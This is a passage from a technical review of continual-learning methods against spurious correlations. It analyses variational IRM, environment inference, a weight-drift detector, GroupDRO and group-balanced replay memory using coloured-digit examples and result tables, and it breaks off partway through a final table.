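With Gaussians, the KL penalty leads to an average instead of an intersection. Suppose that 1,000 images have left the colour weight with a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 1/1,000. Moving the mean to 0.8 costs ½ · 1,000 · 0.2² = 20, which is finite, and 1,000 images from the 90% environment reward the move by the same amount. The total is lowest halfway, at 0.7. In an appendix, Alesiani and colleagues describe a related update as the intersection of the old solution q⁻ and the new optimum q*:

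q⁺ = the distribution p that minimises KL(p ‖ q⁻) + KL(p ‖ q*)

For two Gaussians of equal variance centred on 0.6 and 0.8, this formula also gives a Gaussian centred on 0.7.

Distributions with limited support would make the theorem relevant, but they can exclude too many models. If the first environment allows colour weights from 0.55 to 0.65 and the second from 0.75 to 0.85, no colour-only model is left, which is the desired result. But if the permitted range for shape is also too narrow, sampling error can leave no model, and the theorem requires some overlap.

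### Results on coloured images

The main experiment used coloured digits labelled even or odd, with the same label noise and colour correlations as the original dataset. Each environment had 1,000 training images. Alesiani and colleagues tested three streaming variants: one based on IRMv1, one based on IRM games and one that uses ADMM. The baselines include meta-experience replay with a memory of 100 images. The table gives mean accuracies in per cent over five runs.

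| Method | Training, 2 environments | Test, 2 environments | Test, 6 environments | Test, 10 environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.4 | 12.7 | 11.1 | 10.2 |
| IRMv1 | 85.3 | 9.9 | 9.7 | 10.2 |
| IRM games | 86.3 | 12.8 | 12.2 | 12.4 |
| EWC | 87.4 | 15.7 | 15.6 | 17.7 |
| Meta-experience replay | 87.3 | 14.8 | 15.3 | 15.5 |
| VCL | 89.3 | 24.9 | 15.4 | 10.8 |
| Variational IRMv1 | 51.4 | 46.0 | 47.1 | 31.0 |
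| Variational IRM games | 69.1 | 27.9 | 27.5 | 25.2 |
| Variational IRM with ADMM | 71.3 | 29.6 | 28.8 | 21.8 |

All three variants beat the baselines at every number of environments, variational IRMv1 by a wide margin. But none reached the 50% accuracy of random guessing, let alone the 75% that a classifier using only shape would get. The paper's text reports more than 45% for its extensions of both IRMv1 and IRM games, but only variational IRMv1 achieved that.

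The training score changes how the 46.0% should be read. Variational IRMv1 got only 51.4% of its training images right, which is hardly better than guessing. To estimate what it had learned, suppose that a model follows colour on a fraction a of images, follows shape on a fraction b and guesses on the rest. Its expected scores are

training: 50 + 35a + 25b
test: 50 − 40a + 25b

The table shows the solutions to these equations for the three streaming variants and for an IRMv1 model that Alesiani and colleagues trained on two environments together. Small negative values count as zero.

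| Model | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Follows colour | Follows shape | Guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational IRMv1, stream | 51.4 | 46.0 | 7% | 0% | 93% |
| Variational IRM games, stream | 69.1 | 27.9 | 55% | 0% | 45% |
| Variational IRM with ADMM, stream | 71.3 | 29.6 | 56% | 7% | 37% |
| IRMv1, joint training | 70.7 | 67.5 | 4% | 77% | 19% |

These figures are rough because training scores can include memorised labels and averages can hide differences between runs. Still, the best streaming variant seems to have avoided colour mainly by learning very little. The joint model had clearly learned shape, but it also had 50,000 training images, many more than the streaming models, so the gap between the models is not due to the order of the data alone.

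The tuning may have contributed to this outcome, because Alesiani and colleagues chose hyperparameters partly by accuracy in the test environment. When that environment reverses the colours, a model that guesses scores about 40 points higher than one that has learned the colour rule, so selecting on test accuracy favours settings that prevent learning.

The weight of the prior may also have contributed. VCL sums the loss over all examples, while the continual IRM objective averages it and has a listed β of 1. Taken literally, this gives 1,000 images the weight of one. In a colour-only version of the two-bit example, starting from a standard normal prior, the colour weight after both environments would have a mean of 0.47 and a standard deviation of 0.58. About a fifth of the weights drawn from that distribution would be negative, which would reverse the prediction. The prior's weight cannot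 be the whole explanation, because the ADMM variant had the same β and learned more.

Adding environments did not help. In all of them, colour agreed with the label between 80% and 90% of the time, so it remained predictive in every training environment. If ten environments are evenly spaced in that range, adjacent ones differ by about 1.1 percentage points, which is roughly the sampling error for 1,000 images.

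The results on other images were similar. With two environments, variational IRMv1 scored 48.2% on clothing, 46.5% on Japanese characters and 45.9% on letters. When the background was coloured instead of the digit, it scored 43.3%. The paper gives training scores only for the digits, so it is unclear whether the model was again close to guessing in these tests.

Some of the baseline figures are suspicious. VCL's mean was exactly 24.9% on all four kinds of image, and adding a coreset changed none of its reported scores. This is hard to explain if the images and stored examples had any influence on the results. The advantage over VCL is therefore less certain than the advantage over ERM, whose scores are close to those expected from classifying by colour.

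### Inferring the environments automatically

IRM needs environment labels, which are often missing. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel proposed a way to infer them in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020), known as EIIL. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) gives fairness as one use, since the data may not record which demographic group a person belongs to. EIIL works as follows:

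1. Train an ordinary reference model and then keep it fixed.
2. Give each example a probability of belonging to each of two environments, and adjust these probabilities to make the reference model violate the invariance condition as much as possible.
3. Train a new model with an invariance method, such as IRM, on the inferred environments.

The 90% coloured-digits environment shows why this can work. A reference model that predicts 0.8·X₂ has no IRMv1 penalty there. If the images are split by whether their colour agrees with the label, the gradients are 0.8(0.8 − 1) = −0.16 in the group that agrees and 0.8(0.8 + 1) = 1.44 in the other, for a total penalty of about 2.1. Shape still agrees with the label 75% of the time in both groups, so the new environments expose colour as spurious far more clearly than the original 80% and 90% ones.

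Alesiani and colleagues ran two tests with EIIL, neither of them on a stream. In the first, they trained on two environments together. With environment labels from EIIL, test accuracy was 68.0% for IRMv1 and 68.4% for variational IRMv1, compared with 67.5% and 66.6% with the known labels. The differences are small, but the labels from EIIL worked at least as well as the known ones.

The second test used only the 90% environment, with different numbers of images. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

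| Training images | IRMv1 | IRMv1 with EIIL | Variational IRMv1 with EIIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13.5 | 12.7 | 16.5 |
| 2,000 | 12.7 | 27.8 | 29.3 |
| 5,000 | 10.5 | 29.6 | 30.6 |
| 10,000 | 10.1 | 42.9 | 50.4 |
| 20,000 | 10.1 | 57.4 | 57.6 |
| 50,000 | 9.7 | 67.2 | 67.3 |

The result at 50,000 images is probably the paper's most useful for continual learning. IRMv1 with EIIL learned to rely mostly on shape from a single environment, with no old data and no prior from an earlier task. A continual learner could in principle infer environments within each task and apply IRM there. However, the result required far more data than the stream experiments used, and at 1,000 images EIIL made almost no difference.

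The variational part contributed little at the largest sizes, which is unsurprising because the prior's listed weight in these tests was only one millionth. The paper's claim that variational IRMv1 with EIIL "always outperforms" IRMv1 is true of the averages, but the lead at 50,000 images was 0.1 points, well within the variation between runs.

EIIL also depends on the reference model relying on the spurious feature. Creager and colleagues found that EIIL beat IRM on the coloured digits when more than 20% of the labels were wrong, but failed when fewer than 10% were. With so few wrong labels, shape predicts the label better than colour, so the reference model uses shape. The inferred environments then separate the images whose labels match their shape from those whose labels don't, and the invariance method discards shape. Creager and colleagues left open how to choose a reference model in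 general. On a stream, a model inherited from earlier tasks might be a poor choice if it has already learned to use the invariant feature.

### The sequential invariant information bottleneck

*Sequential Invariant Information Bottleneck* (Zhang, Yu and Chen, 2023) combines IRM with compression instead of a Bayesian prior. IB-IRM does the same for joint training, but here the learner should remove spurious features gradually as environments arrive and keep a compact set of task-relevant features.

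In the two-bit example, compression alone gives no reason to prefer shape or colour, so a model that can keep only one bit would keep colour, which is the better predictor. The invariance part has to make the model keep shape instead, and this requires some record of the earlier environments.

Zhang and colleagues report that their method was effective on three MNIST-like datasets. This does not establish that the model learned shape, because a method can outperform baselines that score 10% to 25% on coloured digits and still do worse than a coin toss, as the variational IRM results show.

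## Detecting spurious features by how their weights drift

Bayesian updating averages the colour weights that suit different environments, whereas the method Javed and colleagues proposed in 2020 uses the differences between them. It trains an ordinary online learner, records how much each weight changes over time, and hides the features whose weights keep changing.

*Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data* (2017) had also used time order to look for constant relations in data with unknown boundaries between environments. It aimed to infer causal relations, whereas Javed and colleagues wanted a test that runs during training and stores no old examples.

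### Why the weights move

The method works on features that are either present (1) or absent (0). Javed and colleagues treat a feature as spurious if its relation to the label drifts over time. A linear predictor that always trains on the latest example has to keep adjusting the weight of such a feature.

For the coloured digits, the ideal logistic regression weight for colour is the logarithm of the odds that colour predicts the label correctly. This is ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 in the 80% environment and ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20 in the 90% one. The ideal weight for shape is ln(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.10 in both. Each change of environment therefore shifts the ideal colour weight by about 0.8 and leaves the shape weight unchanged.

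### The running mean and variance

For each weight w, the learner keeps a running mean u and a running variance v. Whenever the feature is present, it updates them:

u = α·u_old + (1 − α)·w
v = β·v_old + (1 − β)·(w − u)·(w − u_old)

When the feature is absent, both stay the same. The constants α and β lie between 0 and 1, and values closer to 1 give a longer memory. The variance v is the drift score.

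The worked example below follows one colour and one digit just after the stream switches from the 80% to the 90% environment. To make the changes visible in four updates, it uses α = 0.9 and β = 0.8 and lets the colour weight move quickly.

| Update | Colour weight | Colour u | Colour v | Digit weight | Digit u | Digit v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.40 | 1.400 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.100 | 0 |
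| 1 | 1.60 | 1.420 | 0.0072 | 1.12 | 1.102 | 0.00007 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.458 | 0.0318 | 1.08 | 1.100 | 0.00014 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.512 | 0.0783 | 1.11 | 1.101 | 0.00013 |
| 4 | 2.20 | 1.581 | 0.1478 | 1.10 | 1.101 | 0.00011 |

In the first update, the colour's mean moves to 0.9 × 1.40 + 0.1 × 1.60 = 1.42, and its variance becomes 0.2 × 0.18 × 0.20 = 0.0072. After four updates, the colour's score is more than a thousand times the digit's, although the digit's weight has also fluctuated slightly.

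If the colour weight then stayed at 2.20, the mean would catch up and the score would fade. The memory therefore has to be long enough for the pace of change. Javed and colleagues report using α = 0.999 and β = 0.9999, so the variance remembers roughly the last 10,000 appearances of a feature. Each colour appears in about half the images, which makes this about 20,000 steps, or two average stays in an environment. If each environment lasted a million steps, the score would fall to practically zero between switches. (The paper also states that β must be smaller than α, which its own values violate.)

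### Hiding the drifting features

The learner multiplies each feature by a mask σ(gᵢ), where σ is the logistic function. All gᵢ start at 0, which gives every mask the value 0.5. After 500,000 steps, the learner begins to adjust them every 50,000 steps:

gᵢ ← gᵢ − (vᵢ − v̄)/‖v‖²

Here v̄ is the average score and ‖v‖² is the sum of the squared scores. Suppose two colours each have a score of 0.148 and ten digits each have a score of 0.0001. One adjustment lowers the colours' masks from 0.50 to 0.06 and raises the digits' masks to 0.64. A second adjustment with the same scores lowers the colours' masks below 0.004.

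Because this rule compares each feature with the average, it will switch off some features even if none are spurious. If six features score 0.00010 and six score 0.00012, dividing by the tiny ‖v‖² gives a step of about 68, which is enough to switch off the six slightly noisier features completely.

The paper's appendix gives a safer rule that lowers each gᵢ in proportion to that feature's own score. It also lists five million training steps with masking after three million, while the main text lists one million steps with masking after 500,000. It is unclear which version produced the published results, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to try both.

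### The online coloured digits

The test used the stream described in the first section, with ten ready-made features for the digit and two for the colour. At each step the digit had a 65% chance of staying the same and otherwise moved up by one to five places. The learner received no signal when the environment switched.

Javed and colleagues compared the drift method with ordinary online learning and two forms of IRM. Oracle IRM drew separate batches from the two environments, which requires knowing the environment of each example. Online IRM calculated its penalty from only the latest example. After training, the researchers froze each model and tested it for 100,000 steps under the training conditions (the seen part) and another 100,000 with the colour relation reversed (the unseen part). The table gives accuracies in per cent.

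| Method | Seen part | Unseen part |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online learning | 85.03 | 10.01 |
| Online IRM | 85.01 | 9.99 |
| Oracle IRM | 75.01 | 75.00 |
| Drift method | 75.00 | 75.01 |

The drift method matches the shape-only score in both parts, so it has stopped using colour. No other streaming method covered so far comes close on coloured digits, though the others had the harder task of learning from images.

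Tuning does not explain the result. The drift method reached the shape-only solution with 32 of 36 combinations of settings, and oracle IRM did so with 28 of 36. Online IRM never reached it, despite a much wider search over settings. It either relied on colour or, under strong regularisation, learned nothing and scored about 50%.

Another test supports the claim that detecting spurious features this way depends on the order of the data. When Javed and colleagues calculated the same drift score while the learner trained on random draws from a store of 500,000 past examples, the score failed to single out the colours. In shuffled data, colour agrees with the label about 85% of the time throughout, so its weight should not drift.

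### Why a large buffer did not rescue online IRM

Javed and colleagues also gave online IRM a replay buffer. With 100,000 stored examples it scored 85.01% in the seen part and 10.00% in the unseen part, and with 500,000 it scored 85.02% and 9.98%. The smaller buffer already spanned about ten environment switches, so a lack of old data did not cause the low scores in the unseen part.

The problem was that the buffer did not record which environment each example came from. In the two-bit example, a colour weight of 0.7 has equal and opposite gradients in the two environments. Oracle IRM squares each gradient before adding them, so its penalty is above zero. A random batch mixes the environments, so the two gradients cancel before they are squared and the penalty is zero. A larger buffer only makes the mixture more even.

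This is not evidence against replay methods that store a task number with each example, because they can calculate the gradients separately for each task. A buffer may not even need task numbers. If it stored each example's arrival time, a learner could divide it into blocks of a few thousand consecutive examples, and most blocks would come from a single environment. Javed and colleagues did not try this, but some methods for stored datasets use time in a similar way. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) simulates data in which one feature's reliability changes over time and another's stays constant, and lists several methods that can infer environments from the time variable.

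### Searching for features in images

Real images do not arrive with separate features for digit and colour. For these, Javed and colleagues used a small network with one convolutional layer and one fully connected layer, which together produce 100 binary features, and a linear predictor on top. They trained the two lower layers by random search, in a procedure they call perturbations with backtracking:

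1. Change a small random share of the weights in one layer to 0, +1 or, in the fully connected layer, −1.
2. Refit the linear predictor and measure the total drift score and the loss.
3. If the change was to the convolutional layer, keep it only if total drift fell. If it was to the fully connected layer, keep it only if the loss fell.
4. Undo any change that failed its test, and repeat with the other layer.

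The method uses random search because a drift score can take thousands to millions of steps to settle, and calculating gradients through that many steps is impractical. Assigning one goal to each layer keeps the goals from competing directly. If the first layer stops distinguishing red from green, the next layer cannot recover that distinction.

Measuring drift online after every change would have been too slow, so they approximated it by drawing one batch with colour 76% reliable and another with colour 99% reliable, fitting a predictor to each, and adding up the squared differences between the two sets of weights. This uses the same environment labels as oracle IRM. Over 100 perturbations, the approximate score had a correlation of 0.91 with the online score. That is good evidence that the two measure much the same thing, but it does not establish that thousands of keep-or-undo decisions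 would turn out as well with the noisier online score.

The table gives average accuracies in per cent over ten runs. For oracle IRM, Javed and colleagues tried 50 configurations and reported two.

| Method | Seen part | Unseen part |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle IRM, least reliance on colour | 64.8 | 63.9 |
| Oracle IRM, highest average | 73.8 | 63.1 |
| Feature search | 68.8 | 68.7 |
| Feature search, colour always 85% reliable | 84.0 | 14.0 |

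The feature search scored almost the same in both parts, as a model would if it ignored colour and sorted about 87% of the digits correctly into 0–4 and 5–9. Javed and colleagues suspect that careful tuning could bring oracle IRM to a similar level.

The last row is a control with the same settings but a constant correlation. Here the search produced a model that relied on colour. This rules out the explanation that colour is hard for the network or the search to learn, and shows that varying the correlation removed colour.

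The shortcut has its own weakness because it fits the predictors by ridge regression, a form of least squares. Under squared loss, a steady feature's weight can change because a correlated feature has become more reliable. The table shows this for the two-bit example with the 76% and 99% environments, ignoring the small ridge penalty.

| Features in the model | Shape weight, 76% to 99% | Colour weight, 76% to 99% | Total drift |
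|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 0.39 to 0.03 | 0.42 to 0.97 | 0.43 |
| Colour only | – | 0.52 to 0.98 | 0.21 |
| Shape only | 0.50 to 0.50 | – | 0 |

Removing colour gives the lowest score, as it should. But removing shape also halves the drift, so the search would accept that change if it tried it first, and would then have to restore shape in a later step.

Javed and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is random search, which can need too many samples in a large network. Even with the shortcut, searching their network of fewer than 100,000 weights took three to four hours on 48 processor cores. Without the shortcut, each change would need data from at least two environments, or about 20,000 steps at the switching rate of the first experiment, so testing 1,000 changes would take 20 million steps. They suggest sparser networks, more targeted changes and a curriculum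 of easier problems, but tested none of these.

### How much the correlation has to vary

The control with constant colour reflects a limit that more data cannot remove. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves, for a linear model with Gaussian noise, that the data cannot identify the invariant features if the spurious relation is the same in every environment. Under further conditions, the number of examples needed grows as 1/γ², where γ measures how much the spurious relation varies. If the variation fell from ten percentage points to one, roughly 100 times as much data would be needed.

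Javed and colleagues widened the range to 76–99% for the images because a larger difference made both methods work more robustly. They expect real differences to be even larger, which is optimistic. In the bird photographs that Qiao and Low used, for example, the correlation differed by less than two percentage points between environments.

Zhou and colleagues recommend measuring how much each feature's correlation with the label varies across environments before concluding that the algorithm is at fault. They calculate the correlation in every environment, which requires environment labels, and subtract the lowest value from the highest. In the original two-bit example, this gives 0.2 for colour and 0 for shape. The measure resembles an offline drift score, but it treats each feature separately, so a change in colour cannot make shape look unstable.

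Their experiments give less clear evidence that variation helps invariance methods in particular. On their version of the coloured digits, going from no variation to a lot raised worst-group accuracy from 61% to 84% for IRM and from 54% to 76% for ERM, so IRM's lead grew only from 7 points to 8.

They also give a reason why searching for features may always take a lot of computation. If a related problem is as hard as they assume, then in some cases the data are enough to identify the invariant features, but no fast algorithm can find them. On synthetic problems with 20 features, four of them invariant, checking every combination needed up to 27 times fewer samples than the best fast method. There are only 4,845 combinations of four features out of 20, but a neural network has far too many possible features to check this way.

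### Features that disappear

Lesort cites the drift method as an example of work that assumes fully observable data, where good features are always visible. The method's update rule is slightly less strict than that, because it freezes a feature's mean and variance while the feature is absent, and an absent feature contributes nothing to the gradient of the loss. If wheels were missing from one task, their absence would not raise their drift score. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), which analyses a simplified model of features in continual learning, likewise finds that features absent from a new task remain stable, while those whose contribution differs between tasks get overwritten.

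However, the regularisation in the published algorithm undermines this protection by shrinking all the weights by a fixed amount at every step, including those of absent features. If the algorithm is followed literally, the smallest value that Javed and colleagues tried, 0.0001, would reduce a weight of 1.10 to zero after 11,000 steps without the feature. When the feature returned, its weight would climb back, and the detector would record drift in a good feature.

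### Useful features that drift

A feature's relation to the label can also change for reasons unrelated to spuriousness. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) classifies changes in a data stream by their cause. In one of its examples, patients develop resistance to a drug, so the effect of a given dose changes. The dose still causes the outcome, but its weight would drift, so the detector would hide this feature.

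In another of their examples, the treatment's effect on each patient stays the same while the mix of patients changes. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of mild cases and 50% of severe cases recover with treatment, and that doctors treat 20% of mild cases and 80% of severe ones. When half of all cases are severe, 58% of treated patients recover. When only 10% are severe, 78% do. By Javed and colleagues' definition, treatment is now a spurious feature. Barboza and colleagues note that if the data do not record severity, observation alone cannot establish that the treatment's effect stayed constant.

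Discarding every drifting feature is therefore cautious but can hurt performance. It makes sense when a feature's relation to the label may reverse without warning, as in the coloured digits. If the relation changes slowly and labels keep arriving, a learner may do better by keeping the feature and updating its weight.

Lazzaretto, Peters and Pfister (2026), in *Invariance-Based Dynamic Regret Minimization*, take this second approach, building on *Invariant Subspace Decomposition* (2024). Their learner chooses actions and receives rewards, and it splits the reward model's parameters into two parts:

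γₜ = β + δₜ

The method estimates the constant part β from all past data and the changing part δₜ from recent data only. With enough history, the bound on its regret (the reward lost compared with the best choices) depends on the number of changing dimensions instead of the total number. In simulations with two changing dimensions, its regret stayed roughly constant as the total rose from three to ten, while a standard method's regret kept growing.

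Mistaking a constant relation for a changing one also does less harm in the method of Lazzaretto and colleagues than in the drift detector. Their learner estimates more than it needs to but still uses the feature, while the drift detector would discard it. The opposite mistake is worse for their learner, because it then relies on outdated weights.

As it stands, their approach would not solve the coloured digits. It requires the constant and changing parts to be uncorrelated, but shape and colour are correlated because both predict the label. In the two-bit example, the only uncorrelated directions are the sum and the difference of shape and colour. The best weight on the sum changes from 0.60 to 0.66, and the best weight on the difference changes from −0.10 to −0.35, so the method would find no constant part to keep.

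*Learning Time-Aware Causal Representation for Model Generalization in Evolving Domains* (2025) also argues that changing relations can be worth learning, because a cause's influence may change over time. Its method learns static and dynamic causal factors together.

### Criticism and later tests

Alesiani and colleagues object that the drift method works only with binary features, assumes that the spurious aspect (such as colour) is known, and needs careful tuning. The method does need binary features, although the image version can convert other features to binary ones. The objection that the spurious aspect must be known is partly fair. The first experiment supplied colour as a separate feature but did not identify it as spurious. In the image experiment, the method had to discover the features itself, but it used environment labels. The objection about tuning does not fit the published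 results, in which most settings worked, though a stream with a different pace of change would probably need different memory constants. Alesiani and colleagues did not include the drift method among their baselines.

No one seems to have published a rerun of the method, or a test of it on photographs or on a stream with several spurious features. *Continual Causality*, a retrospective on a 2023 event about combining the two fields, lists the method among a few recent attempts to bring causal inference into continual learning, and concludes that it is still unclear how to do this. The more recent papers develop parts of the idea, such as using time to find environments or separating constant from changing relations, but none tests the detector. The only evidence for the near-perfect 75% is therefore one experiment with twelve ready-made features, and the image result depends on a search that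 used knowledge of the environments.

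## Worst-group training and group-balanced memory

The drift detector looks for features whose relation to the label changes over time. Worst-group training instead uses the minority examples in which the spurious feature predicts the wrong label. These examples can expose a shortcut even if the correlation never changes, but a continual learner with a small memory may keep very few of them.

### Adding GroupDRO to a continual learner

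GroupDRO gives more weight to groups with higher losses. The simplest way to use it on a stream is to put its weighted loss in place of the ordinary one and keep the protection against forgetting:

Σ_g q_g R_g(θ) + λ · (penalty for forgetting)

Lee and colleagues combined the two in this way. As with pooled data, grouping examples by label and spurious feature exposes minority examples that a task's average loss can hide. Two labels and two genders give four groups, or 32 if eight tasks are kept separate. The finer division can detect a shortcut that survives in only one task, but it leaves fewer examples in each group.

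The learner must also either keep or reset the group weights when a new task begins. Suppose two groups have losses of 1.0 and 0.2, and the step size η is 0.1. After 50 updates, the group with the higher loss has about 98% of the weight. If the next task reverses the correlation and the losses swap, a learner that kept its weights needs another 50 updates to return to equal weights. Resetting avoids this delay but discards information about which groups are hard. If the next task has new classes, its groups are new too, and the old weights apply only to replayed examples.

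Lee and colleagues do not say whether their weights carried over. They searched values of η from 10⁻⁸ to 1. At the lower end, the weights hardly change, so GroupDRO in effect weights every group equally.

### Minority examples in a small buffer

Suppose 95% of a task's examples follow the spurious correlation and the learner stores 100 examples from the task. A random sample should contain about five minority examples, while a sample balanced across groups contains 50.

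| Worked example, buffer of 100 | Random | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Expected minority examples | 5 | 50 |
| Share of the loss per minority example, if the minority gets half the total weight | 10% | 1% |
| Standard error of the minority error rate, if the true rate is 25% | 19 points | 6 points |

With two labels, the five examples belong to two minority groups, and there is a 15% chance that at least one of these groups is missing from the buffer. The problem grows with the number of tasks. If ten such tasks share the 100 places equally, each task has a 60% chance of having no minority examples in the buffer.

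GroupDRO can only reweight examples that are in memory, and a large weight on five images does not add variety. Once the network has memorised them, their loss falls and GroupDRO moves the weight to other groups. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) cautions that a low training loss on minority groups does not guarantee high test accuracy on them. *Understanding Replay Generalization in Continual Learning* (2026) makes the more general point that the loss on a finite buffer is a biased proxy for the loss on all past data.

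Balancing the buffer helps only if the stream contains minority examples to store. When the correlation is perfect, there are none.

### Group-class balanced greedy sampling

Lee and colleagues proposed a simple method called group-class balanced greedy sampling (BGS). It combines two earlier ideas. GDumb trains a new model from scratch on a small store of examples balanced across classes, and deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only a network's last layer on data balanced across classes and groups. BGS works as follows:

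1. Calculate a quota k = K/(|L|·|A|) for each group. K is the memory's capacity, |L| is the number of classes seen so far (counted separately for each task), and |A| is the number of values the spurious feature can take.
2. When an example arrives, consider storing it only if its group has fewer than k examples in memory.
3. If the memory is full, remove an example from the largest group to make room.
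4. Train on the stream with any continual learning method, then retrain the last layer on the balanced memory.

The method adds no hyperparameters. In replay methods, the balanced memory replaces the usual buffer. The memory sizes in the main experiments give a final quota of five or ten images per group. Even this can be hard to fill, because CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class. When 99% of a class's images are in one version, only five are in the other.

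BGS needs the class, the task number and the value of the spurious feature for each example it considers. This may require less labelling than GroupDRO. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* notes that GroupDRO needs group labels for all training and validation examples. For BGS, someone could stop labelling after finding 50 minority examples, which would take about 1,000 images on average if 5% of the images are minority examples.

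### GroupDRO and BGS compared

Lee and colleagues added GroupDRO to the best-performing continual learning method in each scenario. That method was learning without forgetting (LWF) for the task-incremental objects and the domain-incremental faces, and EEIL, a replay method, for the class-incremental streams. The table gives accuracy followed by bias, in per cent, averaged over tasks and four runs. The bias metric is the difference of classwise accuracy (DCA) for the faces and the bias-flipped misclassification rate (BMR) for the other scenarios.

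| Stream and method | Memory | Method alone | With GroupDRO | With BGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, LWF | 1,000 | 67.8 / 28.3 | 65.6 / 26.1 | 70.5 / 20.6 |
| Objects, LWF | 2,000 | 67.8 / 28.3 | 65.6 / 26.1 | 70.8 / 18.0 |
| Faces, LWF | 160 | 95.5 / 29.4 | 94.3 / 23.7 | 94.9 / 25.5 |
| Faces, LWF | 320 | 95.5 / 29.4 | 94.3 / 23.7 | 94.2 / 23.1 |
| Noisy images, EEIL | 1,000 | 38.0 / 32.7 | 27.2 / 31.4 | 38.0 / 22.3 |
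| Noisy images, EEIL | 2,000 | 46.5 / 26.5 | 33.9 / 28.8 | 43.0 / 17.5 |
| Objects, class-incremental, EEIL | 1,000 | 28.0 / 43.6 | 22.5 / 40.6 | 35.2 / 40.4 |
| Objects, class-incremental, EEIL | 2,000 | 27.4 / 35.6 | 27.8 / 38.3 | 33.0 / 30.8 |

BGS had clearly higher accuracy and lower bias than GroupDRO on the task-incremental objects and the noisy images. Neither was clearly better on the faces, where GroupDRO had less bias than BGS with the smaller memory and slightly more with the larger one, and all three figures varied by two to three points between runs. The paper's statement that GroupDRO had more bias than BGS on the same method is therefore too general.

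The LWF comparisons also favour BGS because LWF stores no images, with or without GroupDRO, while BGS adds a memory of earlier tasks. The EEIL comparisons are fairer because every version has a buffer of the same size. With EEIL, GroupDRO lowered accuracy on the noisy images by more than ten points and hardly changed the bias.

The buffer may explain part of this failure. In those data, one class per task had noise on at least half of its images, and every other class had noise on 5%. A random buffer of 1,000 images for 100 classes holds about ten per class by the end, so about 60% of those other classes would have no noisy image in the buffer. Lee and colleagues suggest another cause, which is that GroupDRO and a continual learning method are difficult to tune together.

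### What balancing costs

Adding BGS lowered the bias measure in 49 of the 50 published comparisons and raised accuracy in 28. The one increase in bias was for a replay method on the faces, where DCA rose from 26.3% to 28.2%. A few of the published figures appear to be wrong. The accuracy of fine-tuning with BGS differs by ten points between two tables, and two of the 50 bias figures are identical to the accuracies beside them, including the variation between runs.

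Plain replay shows the effect of BGS most clearly, since BGS changes which images it stores but not how many. On the task-incremental objects, bias fell from 29.2% to 21.8% with the smaller buffer and from 25.6% to 18.1% with the larger one. The accuracy losses were fairly small, at 0.5 and 1.6 points respectively.

On the face images, accuracy fell in 11 of 12 comparisons. Bias fell most for elastic weight consolidation, from 28.4% to 16.0%, but accuracy also fell, from 95.0% to 88.5%. DFR without memory of earlier tasks had a DCA of 23.3%, about the same as LWF with the larger balanced memory. Storing balanced old data therefore seems to matter less when the same four groups recur in every task.

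The experiments do not isolate the effect of balancing, because BGS also retrains the last layer. Retraining that layer on a random buffer of the same size would show how much of the gain comes from retraining alone.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the features beneath the last layer may still be biased, and one result suggests that this matters. When they combined BGS with iCaRL, which classifies images by comparing their features with class averages, they retrained the whole network. On the noisy images with the smaller memory, bias fell from 38.3% to 14.8% and accuracy rose from 30.2% to 34.8%, one of the largest improvements in the study. The different type of classifier could also have contributed.

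They also point out that balancing is difficult when a task has several spurious features or one that varies continuously. With 100 classes and three binary features, for example, a memory of 1,000 images holds only 1.25 images per group.

### Learning without group labels

Capitani and colleagues try to balance the memory without knowing the spurious feature. Their method, Learning without Shortcuts (LwS), relies on networks often learning an easy shortcut early in training. Examples that follow the shortcut then have lower losses than examples that contradict it.

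For each task, LwS takes these steps:

1. Pass the images through a frozen pretrained network and divide those with the same label into clusters, using k-means with k = 8.
2. Train the model to predict both the label and the cluster of each image, giving more weight to small clusters with high losses.
3. After five epochs, calculate each image's loss on the label and divide the range of losses into n equal intervals, or bins.
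4. Give each bin an equal share of the task's places in memory, and store images until that share is full.

The weight of cluster c, with N_c images, is

w_c = (1/N_c) · average of (label loss + γ · cluster loss)

For example, a cluster of 100 images with an average combined loss of 0.9 gets 30 times the weight of a cluster of 1,000 images with an average combined loss of 0.3. This weighting resembles GroupDRO with inferred groups, but it applies to all the clusters instead of concentrating on the worst one.

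In the main experiments, the memory held 1,024 images. By the eighth task, each task has 128 places, or 32 per bin with four bins. If 95% of the images follow the shortcut, 128 random images would include only about six that do not. LwS can store many more of these if they fall mainly into the higher bins. It also stores the model's old cluster outputs with each image and penalises later changes to those outputs.

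Blurred images and wrong labels can also cause high loss, so loss is an imperfect way to identify images that contradict a shortcut. In the coloured digits, a model that used only colour would have the same high loss on every image whose colour disagreed with its label, so the bins would separate the groups perfectly. But if the model had already learned something about shape, the randomly flipped labels would also raise the loss, and the bins would mix the groups.

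### Results of Learning without Shortcuts

Capitani and colleagues built two streams of eight tasks from the CelebA face photographs. Each task is to classify a different attribute, such as eyeglasses or blond hair, and gender matches the label in 95% of the training images. A third stream has four tumour-detection tasks in which the hospital that supplied a tissue image correlates with the diagnosis. Its test set also includes images from a fifth hospital absent from training.

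The baselines were fine-tuning, ordinary replay methods, the method of Jeon and colleagues, and two debiasing methods (BPA and ClusterFix) with and without replay. The baselines did not include GroupDRO. BGS, which used the true group labels, served as a reference. The table gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy, in per cent over three runs.

| Method | Faces 1 | Faces 2 | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
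| Guessing | 50.0 / 50.0 | 50.0 / 50.0 | 50.0 / 50.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 14.9 / 60.1 | 8.1 / 56.1 | 48.5 / 85.8 |
| DER++ | 21.8 / 61.3 | 18.0 / 60.9 | 53.4 / 82.6 |
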